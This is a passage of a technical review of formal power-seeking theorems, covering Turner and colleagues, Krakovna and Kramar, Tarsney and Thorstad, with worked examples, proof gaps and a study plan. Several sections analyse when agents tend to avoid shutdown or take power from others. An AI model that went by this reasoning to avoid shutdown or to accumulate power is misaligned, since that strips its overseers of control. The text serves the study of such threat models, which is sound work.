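Turner and colleagues give every member of an orbit the same weight, but they acknowledge in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some members than others. How much this matters depends on how many members favour each option. For the rewards 0 to 5 at γ = ½, 396 assignments favour right and 212 favour left, so left becomes more probable if each assignment that favours it is more than about 1.87 times as likely as each one that favours right.

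Thorstad calls rearranged goals "motivationally inert". An agent acts on its own values, so what it would do with rearranged values matters only if it could easily have had them. In his example, someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a person who prefers robbery, but that doesn't show that the first person could easily have preferred it. Adding blackmail and murder to the options multiplies the rearrangements that favour crime without making crime much more likely.

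A larger lead in the count therefore isn't enough to answer the objection, since each rearrangement may carry less weight as their number grows. Turner and colleagues rely instead on the difficulty of specifying a good reward function. Thorstad expects a capable learner with reasonably good training data to do much better than a random rearrangement. As evidence, he reports asking GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The refusal shows that the model can recognise a terrible plan when someone describes it, but it is weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do when acting on its own. The disagreement is about how training shapes values, and the original theorems don't model training.

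### Agents that don't optimise

The pairing argument also works for agents that aren't optimal if their decision rule is retargetable, meaning that rearranging a parameter, such as the reward function, can reverse the choice. Turner and Tadepalli replace visit distributions with outcome lotteries, which are vectors that spread a total weight of 1 over finitely many outcomes, such as states, whole trajectories or items the agent receives. A visit distribution rescaled to sum to 1 is an outcome lottery, and its value is still a dot product.

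The general theorem covers every decision rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. Suppose the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one, and each of the n swaps that produce these copies leaves the full set of options unchanged. Then, in every orbit, the utility functions for which the rule favours the larger set outnumber those for which it favours the smaller set by at least n to one.

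In the long run, the agent in the six-state example can stay in O, A or B. Swapping O with A or with B leaves this list of options unchanged, so n = 2. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the three states in six ways, and the results under four rules are as follows.

| Rule | Right more likely | Tie | Left more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the highest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Choose the lowest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
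| Choose at random, with odds proportional to e^utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Choose at random among options worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Turner and Tadepalli write that two thirds of the assignments strictly favour the larger set under all four rules, but by their figures only one third do under the last rule. The claimed ratio of at least two to one still holds, because no assignment favours left.

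At γ = ½ the theorem doesn't apply directly to the example, because the swap turns f_B into a route that doesn't exist.

An agent that minimises reward goes right as often as one that maximises it. The tendency therefore comes from the number of options and doesn't require competence at maximising reward. It does require retargetability, which a rule that always goes left doesn't have.

The comparison also depends on whether the parameter assigns reward to actions or to later outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player starts on a platform and has five actions. Suppose the player dies unless it climbs down the ladder at once. If rewards attach to the first action, most reward functions favour one of the four fatal actions. If they attach to later outcomes, most favour climbing down, because a living player can bring about far more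 of them.

For learning algorithms, retargetability depends on exploration. DQN isn't good enough to leave the first room of the game, so changing the reward can't make it go elsewhere. Another algorithm might be able to explore three more rooms, with a reward that depends on the items the player holds at the end. If this algorithm learns to stay in the first room, the key there must be worth more than the sword outside, so swapping the two values makes it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable and have a stronger tendency to seek power.

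### Goals that fit the training data

Training partly constrains an agent's goals, and Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to take this into account. They assume that an agent learns some reward function from its "training-compatible goal set", which contains every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in the states it visited during training is optimal. Training does not constrain the rewards of unvisited states, so we can exchange those rewards and stay inside the set, and the count then covers only these exchanges.

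They illustrate the set with CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always at the end of the level during training. A reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end both fit the training data. When Lauro Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, their agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put a trained agent in a new state where one action shuts it down. In their model, shutdown gives its reward only once and no reward is negative. Let n be the number of reachable states that the agent can visit more than once in expectation, after discounting. If shutdown is strictly best, its reward must exceed the reward of each of these n states, because otherwise visiting one of them repeatedly would give at least as much in total. Exchanging the shutdown reward with the reward of one of these states lets the agent collect the larger reward repeatedly, so it avoids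 shutdown. The n possible exchanges put the larger reward in n different places, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least n/(n + 1) of each orbit within the set.

In the five-state variant, A and B are the states the agent can visit repeatedly. It gets there on the second step, so its visits, discounted from the first step, total γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ), which is more than 1 when γ is above ½. At any such γ, at least two thirds of the compatible goals avoid O.

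When O gave its reward forever, some orbits favoured O even at γ = 0.9. Giving the reward only once prevents this, and is also why negative rewards are banned. Policies no longer all have the same total number of visits, so adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is best. An agent whose rewards are all negative has a reason to shut down quickly.

Krakovna and Kramar also explicitly assume that the agent learns a goal, the process is finite, the discount rate is high, and the agent cannot return to any training state from the new one. The proof also seems to need the reverse, that no action in a training state leads to a new state. Otherwise, raising the reward of a new state could make the agent's training behaviour suboptimal, and the rearranged reward function would no longer be in the set. This condition holds for new levels of a game, but not for a robot that could have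 walked out of its training area.

The most doubtful assumption is that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. CoinRun suggests otherwise, because the agent continued a pattern from training when the coin was in a new place, and arbitrary rewards on unvisited states would rarely produce that behaviour. If learned goals generally extend such patterns, we need to know whether the patterns favour shutdown, which we can't learn by counting rearrangements.

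### Decision trees in place of Markov decision processes

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, objects that the earlier theorems assume too much about goals and environments. For instance, they assume the agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards, which is only one kind of goal. He uses finite decision trees, in which the agent chooses at some points, chance decides at others, and every path ends in one of at least three outcomes. The agent can have any utility function over these outcomes and maximises its expected value.

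Each strategy in a tree gives a lottery, which assigns a probability to every outcome. Because agents can randomise, the set of lotteries available in a tree is a polytope, like the convex hull of F(s). An agent's highest expected utility from the tree is the largest dot product of its utility vector with a lottery in this set. Tarsney therefore also compares sets of vectors by how often each contains the best one. Unlike the vectors in F(s), lotteries depend only on where paths end, so delays along the way have no effect.

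Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's goals by a distribution over utility functions that doesn't change when we permute the outcomes. The distribution must also give positive probability to every region of utility functions and zero probability to valuing all outcomes equally. The permutation condition serves the same purpose as the orbits.

Tarsney's simplest result doesn't need that condition. If one subtree offers every lottery that another offers, no agent can do better by choosing the smaller one. If H had a third door leading to O, going right would offer everything in the long run that going left offers, so no reward function would make left strictly better. We wouldn't need to rearrange any rewards or decide how much each rearrangement should count. Tarsney suggests that survival is often close to this case, because a living agent could usually get much the same result as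 a dead one by doing nothing. But he grants that most real choices close off some possibilities, so one subtree will rarely offer everything that another does.

The counterpart of a copy is "permuted inclusion", where some relabelling of the outcomes carries one set of lotteries into the other. An agent with unknown goals is then at least as likely to choose the larger set, but not always strictly more likely. For example, with three outcomes, one action might give them probabilities (½, ⅓, ⅙), while the other offers a choice between (⅓, ½, ⅙) and (⅙, ⅔, ⅙). The third outcome always has probability ⅙, so the choice depends only on which of the other two the agent prefers, and the two actions are equally likely to be chosen.

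Tarsney proves a strict version for cases where the relabelled set lies in the interior of the larger one, a stronger condition than the result needs. In the six-state example, the long-run options on the right form edge AB of triangle OAB. An edge has no interior within the triangle, so Tarsney's condition fails, yet an agent with unknown goals goes right with probability 2/3 if ties have probability 0. Corollary 6.14 covers this case.

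He also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict which one such agents are likely to choose. Suppose there are three outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other two equally likely. The other option lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others.

| Utilities | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome |
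|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

An easily pleased agent wants protection from the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance at the one good outcome. Symmetry doesn't determine which kind is more common. The five-state variant at γ = ½ had the same problem, since different orbits favoured different actions.

Tarsney concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis has some truth but may predict little. If future AI agents have many rivals, and seeking power is risky and requires sacrifices, their options will often have no ranking. The thesis predicts more about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power (the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty), because almost any goal would make such power attractive. Tarsney doesn't argue that the goals of real systems are close to random.

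### Power for the agent and power over others

Thorstad argues that even if most goals favour avoiding shutdown, this doesn't show that many intelligent agents would pursue some goal far enough to disempower humanity permanently, which a case for catastrophe needs. He points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. In his view, shutdown avoidance answers the objection that we could turn off an agent that was trying to disempower us, but it doesn't show that agents would try. POWER measures how well an agent can achieve its goals, which may be harmless ones such as saving the whales.

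Turner and colleagues conjecture that, when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but say they don't yet formally understand "if, when, or why" policies that seek POWER disempower others. Tarsney points out that power in his sense need not come at anyone's expense. If friends ordering a pizza would all go along with any suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. But when people want different things and won't defer, one person can be sure of getting their way only if the others can't prevent it. Tarsney leaves open when gaining power requires taking it from others.

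### Agents that can't see the full state

An agent that doesn't know which state it is in can keep a belief, a probability distribution over the states, and update it after each action and observation. These beliefs are the states of a new Markov decision process, which the agent observes fully.

The original theorems can't be applied directly to this new process, because they would permute rewards among beliefs as if each belief could have any reward. A belief split evenly between A and B must have a reward equal to the average of R(A) and R(B), so the permutations must act on the hidden states. The discounted sum of the agent's expected beliefs is its visit distribution over those states. Its options therefore still form a set of vectors like F(S), limited to policies that use only what the agent has observed.

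The conclusion sometimes still holds. In a variant of the six-state example, O, A and B are each replaced with a pair of terminal states, and a coin toss decides which member of the pair the agent enters. Even an agent that never observes anything can choose among three 50/50 mixtures, one on the left and two on the right. Exchanging the O pair with either of the other pairs leaves the list of long-run options unchanged, so Turner and Tadepalli's theorem applies, and right leads by at least two to one in every orbit that isn't entirely tied.

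In other cases, hiding the state removes the advantage. Suppose going right leads to one of two halls with equal probability, and the agent can't tell them apart. In one hall the left door leads to A and the right door to B, and in the other the doors are reversed. Whatever the agent does, it ends up in A or B with equal probability, so the right side now has only one option. If one of O, A and B has reward 1 and the others 0, right has the higher long-run average in two of the three arrangements, but if one has reward 0 and the others 1, left has the higher average in two of the three. With independent uniform rewards, each side is best with probability ½.

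If a sign identified the agent's hall, the agent could again choose between A and B, and the average best value on the right would rise from ½ to ⅔. Tarsney points out that, in general, free information never removes a lottery, because the agent can ignore what it learns. Gathering information is therefore one way to gain power.

Memory also matters when the agent can't see the state. If every state looks the same, an agent without memory must use the same action probabilities in all of them. In the six-state example it can go left twice or right twice, but it can't be sure of reaching A, which requires going right and then left. An agent that counts its steps can be sure of reaching it. The set of options must therefore include policies with memory, and over an infinite horizon there can be infinitely many of these. Turner and Tadepalli write that they don't currently see how to apply their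 main counting theorem to partially observable processes with infinitely many states.

### Near copies

Turner and colleagues leave "almost similar" sets to future work, noting that irregular chance events can make the similarity condition hard to satisfy. For example, an agent that settles in A or B might spend 90 per cent of its time in the room it chose and 10 per cent in the other, while an agent in O stays there all the time. The condition then fails because relabelling the rooms cannot turn a permanent stay into a 90–10 split.

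The rewards 1, 0.95 and 0 can be assigned to O, A and B in six ways. When the agent can stay in either room permanently, it goes right in four of them. With the 90–10 split, it goes right in only two, because the right side offers at most 0.9 when O has 0.95. For independent uniform rewards, the probability that right is best falls only from 2/3 to 19/30. So a small flaw in the copy makes little difference for this distribution but is enough to refute the claim about every orbit.

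A weaker claim survives. Suppose that each relabelled vector of the smaller set U is so close to some vector in the larger set W that their values never differ by more than η. If r favours U by more than 2η, the reversal argument becomes

best(U, φ·r) ≤ best(W, r) + η < best(U, r) − η ≤ best(W, φ·r).

So every win for U by more than 2η still has a twin that favours W, but other wins may not. In the example, η is 0.1 and left wins by 0.145 and 0.05, both below the threshold of 0.2.

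Liu and Li, who don't discuss power-seeking, study a more general kind of map between sets of occupancy measures. They look for a matrix M that turns every occupancy measure of one process into an occupancy measure of another, and a relabelling is a special case. Write the flow constraints of the two processes as Kx = μ and K′x′ = μ′. Then M has the required property if there are matrices Y and W with

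M ≥ YK, Yμ ≥ 0, K′M = WK and Wμ = μ′.

Here W is a matrix, not the larger set. For any feasible x, the first two conditions give Mx ≥ YKx = Yμ ≥ 0, and the other two give K′Mx = WKx = Wμ = μ′. Checking these finitely many conditions therefore covers infinitely many occupancy measures, but K depends on γ, so the check must be repeated for each discount rate.

A matrix of this kind could describe the 90–10 split, but it couldn't replace the swap in the proof. The matching reward function averages the rewards of A and B, so it is generally not a rearrangement of the original rewards. The reversal argument also needs a map that undoes itself, and mixing two rooms a second time only mixes them further. A matrix with non-negative entries and columns that sum to 1 must be a permutation if its inverse also has no negative entries. Mixing matrices look more useful for finding the closest match between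 two sets and bounding η. Liu and Li give conditions for checking a proposed matrix but leave the problem of finding one to future work.

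## How much of this must a reader know to check a power-seeking proof?

To check the central argument, a reader needs only dot products, the maximum of a finite set, permutations, and the fact that some deterministic policy is optimal from every state. The rest of Turner and colleagues' proof appendix mostly deals with limits, strict inequalities and dominated vectors, and does not use the linear program.

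### What each step uses

| Fact | Where it enters | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| A policy's value is f·r | Definition 3.5 | Every result |
| One deterministic policy is optimal from every state | E.46, E.50 | Every discounted result |
| Relabelling vectors and rewards together leaves values unchanged | E.17 | Every result |
| A larger set has at least as high a maximum | E.12, E.21, E.26 | Every result |
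| The pairing argument | E.16 | Every claim about "most" |
| Dropping dominated vectors doesn't lower the maximum | E.10 to E.12 | Copies that cover only non-dominated options |
| Two distinct vectors tie with probability 0 | E.7, E.8 | The proof of E.10 |
| The same vectors are non-dominated at every discount rate | E.30, E.32 to E.34 | Copies of non-dominated options, strict claims |
| Visits are rational functions of γ | E.4, E.5 | Limits at γ = 0 and γ = 1 |
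| Optimal policies change finitely often as γ varies | E.35, E.36 | Optimality probability at γ = 0 and γ = 1 |
| Dominated convergence | E.45, E.50 | POWER and action probabilities at γ = 0 and γ = 1 |
| All vectors have the same total | E.3, E.52 | The scale of POWER, and a repair to E.20 |
| A non-dominated vector is strictly best with positive probability | E.20 | Strict claims |
| Flow constraints, strong duality, any algorithm for the linear program | Nowhere | Nothing |

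The dominated convergence theorem lets us swap a limit and an average when one quantity with a finite average bounds everything we are averaging. Turner and colleagues use it because POWER at γ = 1 is a limit of averages over reward functions. A reader checking a claim about a single reward function can skip the theorem, because there is nothing to average.

Ties matter for the weaker claims as well as the strict ones, because the proof of Lemma E.10 has to break them. A reader who prefers the geometric argument about corners can skip that row.

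The first five rows are enough for a single reward function at one discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, if the larger set contains a copy of the whole smaller set. The six-state example meets these conditions, so a reader who understands those rows can check by hand that, for any six rewards, at least as many rearrangements favour going right as favour going left.

### Why the linear program drops out

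The "dual formulation" of optimal value in the appendix requires no duality theorem, because the equation is true by Definition 3.5.

The proof of Proposition 6.9 uses another equation that resembles the flow constraints. The visits from s equal one visit to s plus γ times the average visits from the next state. This equation splits a trajectory at its first step, whereas a flow constraint groups the visits to one state by where the agent came from.

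The Bellman equations, which relate the value of a state to the values of the next states, give the formula behind the rational functions. Turner and colleagues also use them in Proposition E.30 to move optimal policies from one discount rate to another.

Theorem 6.13, the result about average reward, doesn't use the linear program either. Its proof applies Lemma E.28, which also handles optimality probability at discount rates below 1, to recurrent state distributions. Turner and colleagues give no reason for two steps in the proof, equations 216 and 218. A policy is average-optimal only if it earns the best average from every state, but these equations compare averages only from state s.

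If a policy π earns the best average reward from s, then some policy that is average-optimal from every state has the same recurrent state distribution from s. π also earns the best average from every state it can reach from s, because a shortfall in any of them would lower the average from s. We can build the required policy by following π in those states and, elsewhere, a policy that is average-optimal from every state, which exists by Blackwell's theorem. The combined policy keeps π's recurrent state distribution from s. It is also average-optimal from all other states, because an agent that enters π's states earns the best average available there, and one that never enters them behaves like the average-optimal policy.

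The linear program still helps a reader picture the options that matter, as corners of a polytope, and check a list of visit distributions numerically. A wrong entry in a vector usually breaks a flow constraint. A missing vector is harder to notice, but a solver can find the best value over all policies for any chosen reward function. If that value is higher than the best value on the list, the list is incomplete. Cevher considers it an advantage of the linear program that optimality requires only a numerical objective, not value functions or fixed-point equations.

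Turner and colleagues also published code that computes POWER and optimality probability for small deterministic processes with independent uniform rewards.

### A gap in Proposition E.20

In Proposition E.20, Turner and colleagues state that a non-dominated vector is strictly best with positive probability if the reward distribution can produce every combination of rewards within some range. The proposition covers any finite set of vectors, not only visit distributions. In Equation 29 of the proof, they assume that shrinking the rewards and adding a constant, to fit them into the range, never changes which vector is best.

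Scaling all rewards down by the same positive factor doesn't change how the vectors rank by value, but adding a constant c to every reward adds c times the sum of a vector's entries to its value. The ranking is therefore guaranteed to stay the same only if all the vectors have the same sum.

The set {(0, 0), (1, 0)} is a counterexample when both rewards lie between 1 and 2. The vector (0, 0) is non-dominated because it is strictly best for the rewards (−1, 0). Dividing these rewards by 4 and adding 1.5 gives (1.25, 1.5), which is within the range. But (1, 0) is now worth 1.25, while (0, 0) is still worth 0. The vector (0, 0) is never best for rewards between 1 and 2.

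The strict parts of Lemmas E.21 and E.26 cite the proposition, and Lemmas E.24, E.27 and E.28 have the same gap because they rely on those two. For example, the sets {(1, 0)} and {(0, 0), (1, 0)} both have an average best value of 1.5 when rewards are independent and uniform between 1 and 2. But Lemma E.24 implies that the larger set has a strictly higher average for every continuous, bounded distribution of independent, identically distributed rewards.

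Adding the assumption of equal totals repairs the proposition. Visit distributions have equal totals, as do recurrent state distributions and the vectors in POWER, so this gap doesn't affect any of the theorems about Markov decision processes. It would matter if someone used the lemma in a model with unequal totals, such as Krakovna and Kramar's, in which shutdown gives its reward only once. There, one could instead assume that the range of rewards extends on both sides of 0, since shrinking the rewards is then enough.

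Turner's dissertation reprints much of this appendix with lemma numbers five higher, so E.24 becomes D.29. The totals to check are at D.25 in that version.

### A gap that equal totals don't close

Lemma E.26 is about the chance that a set X contains a vector at least as good as every vector in a shortened list Y′. Putting the missing vectors back into both X and Y′ can't lower this chance. Turner and colleagues add that it strictly raises the chance if one of the missing vectors is non-dominated, but this is false. Let X and Y′ both be {(1, 0)}, and let the missing vector be (0, 1). The two vectors have equal totals and (0, 1) is non-dominated, but the chance is 1 before and after.

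This explains why the second half of Theorem 6.13 can fail in stochastic environments. In the earlier counterexample with rooms X and Y, the extra option is best only when the copy already beats the smaller set, so it adds no wins.

A strict claim about optimality probability therefore needs the stronger condition that, for some reward function, the extra vector is strictly best and some vector outside the larger set beats every member of the copy. The six-state example meets this condition if B has the highest reward, O the next highest, and the other states equal, lower rewards. Then f_B is best, and f_O beats f_A. Corollary 6.14 meets it in the same way. The strict claim about optimality probability in Proposition 6.9 relies on the same lemma, so a reader should check the condition in each application.

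Strict claims about POWER don't need it. POWER averages the best value, and a vector that is sometimes strictly best always raises that average.

### Smaller slips

The proof of Lemma E.16, the pairing argument, is loosely worded. Turner and colleagues say that the relabelling acts injectively, meaning it never sends two different distributions to the same one, because it is not in the "stabilizer" of the permutation group. But a stabilizer is the set of permutations that leave a particular object unchanged, so the group doesn't have one in this sense. The condition is also unnecessary, since every permutation acts injectively.

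The lemma also needs the class of distributions to include every relabelling of its members. Suppose the class contained only "reward 1 at O" in the six-state example. Left is better for that reward function, so the lemma's hypothesis would hold trivially, and the lemma would imply that left is at least as good for most of the orbit. That is false, because right is better for three members of the orbit and left for only two. The theorems use either all distributions or all bounded ones, and both classes include every relabelling of their members.

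The end of the proof of Proposition 6.9 skips a step when rewards tie. The proposition is about all of the weaker action's vectors, but Lemma E.49 covers only those that are non-dominated among all the agent's options. Suppose one door leads to room A, another to room B, and a third to either room at random. The third door's vector is dominated, but taking that door is optimal if A and B tie for the highest reward. Running the argument with every vector of the weaker action fixes this, since the proposition already assumes a copy of them all.

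According to Lemma E.22, a continuous reward distribution must be able to produce every value in some interval. A uniform distribution on a "fat Cantor set", which has positive length but contains no interval, is a counterexample. Assuming that the density is positive throughout some interval avoids the problem.

There are also misprints. Equation 66 has the smaller set A where it should have the larger set B, so the printed lines imply that a probability is less than itself. Equation 164 has F_nd,a′ where it should have F_a. The definition of F_Z in the proof of Lemma E.49 refers to the action at s instead of the action at s′.

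### Machine-checked mathematics

A proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof against the rules of logic, would not have accepted equation 29 without the assumption of equal totals. Several groups have used proof assistants for Markov decision processes.

Chevallier and Fleuriot (2021), in *Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL*, formalised finite Markov decision processes with rewards. They derived the Bellman equation and a vector formula for the value of any policy, and proved that a universally optimal policy exists when the discount factor is below 1. They also verified two standard algorithms for finding good policies: value iteration, which gets within any chosen distance of the optimum in finite time, and policy iteration, which reaches it exactly. Johannes Hölzl had already formalised Markov chains and Markov decision processes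 in the Isabelle proof assistant.

*CertRL* (2020) does similar work in another proof assistant, Coq. It proves that value iteration converges and that the standard method of improving a stationary policy works. In *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2022), Schäffeler and Abdulaziz verified methods for solving these processes. *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (2024) extends verification to approximate solutions. It cites a formal proof of the simplex algorithm, a standard way of solving linear programs.

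These libraries include a proof that some policy is optimal from every state. To prove a power-seeking theorem with them, one would need to add visit distributions, relabellings of the states, copies and orbits. For a single reward function, the rest of the argument involves only finite sums and finite sets, so it should be short. POWER would take longer because it involves averages over continuous distributions and limits in γ.

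A formal proof wouldn't show whether the states were well chosen. The version of the six-state example with three off states would pass the same checks as the original but has the opposite conclusion.

### How to check a new theorem

Suppose someone proposes the following theorem. An agent chooses between two branches, and all the final rooms are the same number of steps away. If the right branch has more final rooms, then going right is at least as likely to be optimal for most reward functions, at every discount rate. The theorem sounds plausible, and the six-state example fits this pattern.

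Here is a small environment to test it on. Going left from S leads to hall L, where two doors open into separate corridors, each ending in its own final room. Going right leads to hall R, then to a single corridor K, which opens into three final rooms. There are eleven states, and every final room is three steps from S.

1. **Write the options as vectors.** At γ = ½, each left route has visits of 1 to S, ½ to L, ¼ to one left corridor and ¼ to its room. Each right route has 1 for S, ½ for R, ¼ for K and ¼ for one of the three rooms. All five totals are 2, as they should be.

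2. **Check what the theorem counts.** The value of an option must be a dot product with the rewards, and the theorem must allow every rearrangement of those rewards. Both hold here. If the rewards were tied to actions, or some states had to keep equal rewards, the count would change.

3. **Look for the swap.** It must carry the whole smaller set into the larger one at every discount rate in the claim, and it must undo itself. The proposed theorem fails at this step. The two left routes pass through different corridors, while all the right routes pass through K. A relabelling can't send two corridors to one.

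4. **Check the agent's other options.** For a claim about which action is optimal, remove the members of the larger set that aren't in the copy. The swap must then map the remaining list to itself. With only two actions at S, this is automatic once a copy exists.

5. **Test any strict claim separately.** Look for a reward function that makes an extra option best while something outside the larger set beats the whole copy.

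6. **Count some small orbits.** The lack of a copy shows only that this method of proof fails. To disprove the claim, we need an orbit in which the smaller set wins. Useful ones to try have one good state, one bad state, or several rewards close to the top and one far below.

7. **Divide the states differently.** See whether another reasonable description of the same environment reverses the result.

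Counting takes a few minutes in this case, and the results are the same for every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

| Rewards | Left better | Right better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in one state, 0 in the others | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| −1 in one state, 0 in the others | 2 | 1 | 8 |

The orbit with one bad state disproves the theorem. An agent on the left can avoid a bad corridor by using the other door, but an agent on the right has to pass through K. So going left is better when the bad state is R or K, and going right is better only when the bad state is L. Someone who tried only rewards of 1 would have seen an even split and might have missed the problem.

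Two changes would each rescue the claim. The first is to require the right hall to have three separate corridors, each with its own room. Swapping L with R, and the two left corridors and rooms with two of those on the right, then gives a copy of the left side within the right. The second is to restrict the theorem to average reward, so that corridors no longer matter and Theorem 6.13 applies to the five final rooms. If the rooms' rewards are drawn independently from one continuous distribution, right is then best with probability 3/5.

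For larger examples, a short program can go through an orbit and compare the best dot product on each side. It should use exact fractions, because rounding errors can make a tie look like a strict inequality. A reward function with eleven different values has an orbit of 11! members, or about 40 million, so reward functions with only two or three different values are a better place to start.

### What to study, and in what order

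The times below are rough estimates for someone who is comfortable with school algebra and basic probability.

| Topic | What to work through | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors, dot products and permutation matrices | The opening chapters of any linear algebra text | 3–5 |
| Finite Markov decision processes | The existence of a policy that is optimal from every state, for example in Agarwal and colleagues | 4–6 |
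| Visit distributions | All the vectors of the six-state example, by hand | 2 |
| The POWER argument at a fixed γ | Lemmas E.17, E.21, E.24 and E.16, without the strict parts | 3–4 |
| Optimality probability | Lemmas E.26 to E.28, then Proposition 6.9 | 4–6 |
| Limits and average reward | Rational functions, dominated convergence, then Theorem 6.13 | 5–8 |
| Strict claims | Propositions E.20 and E.3, with the counterexamples above | 3–4 |

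The first five rows take 16 to 23 hours to learn and are enough to check the main claims at any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. All seven rows take 24 to 35 hours. Readers who know reinforcement learning can probably start at the third row. The linear program takes perhaps another four hours. It is easiest to learn after working out some visit distributions by hand, because its unknowns will then be familiar.
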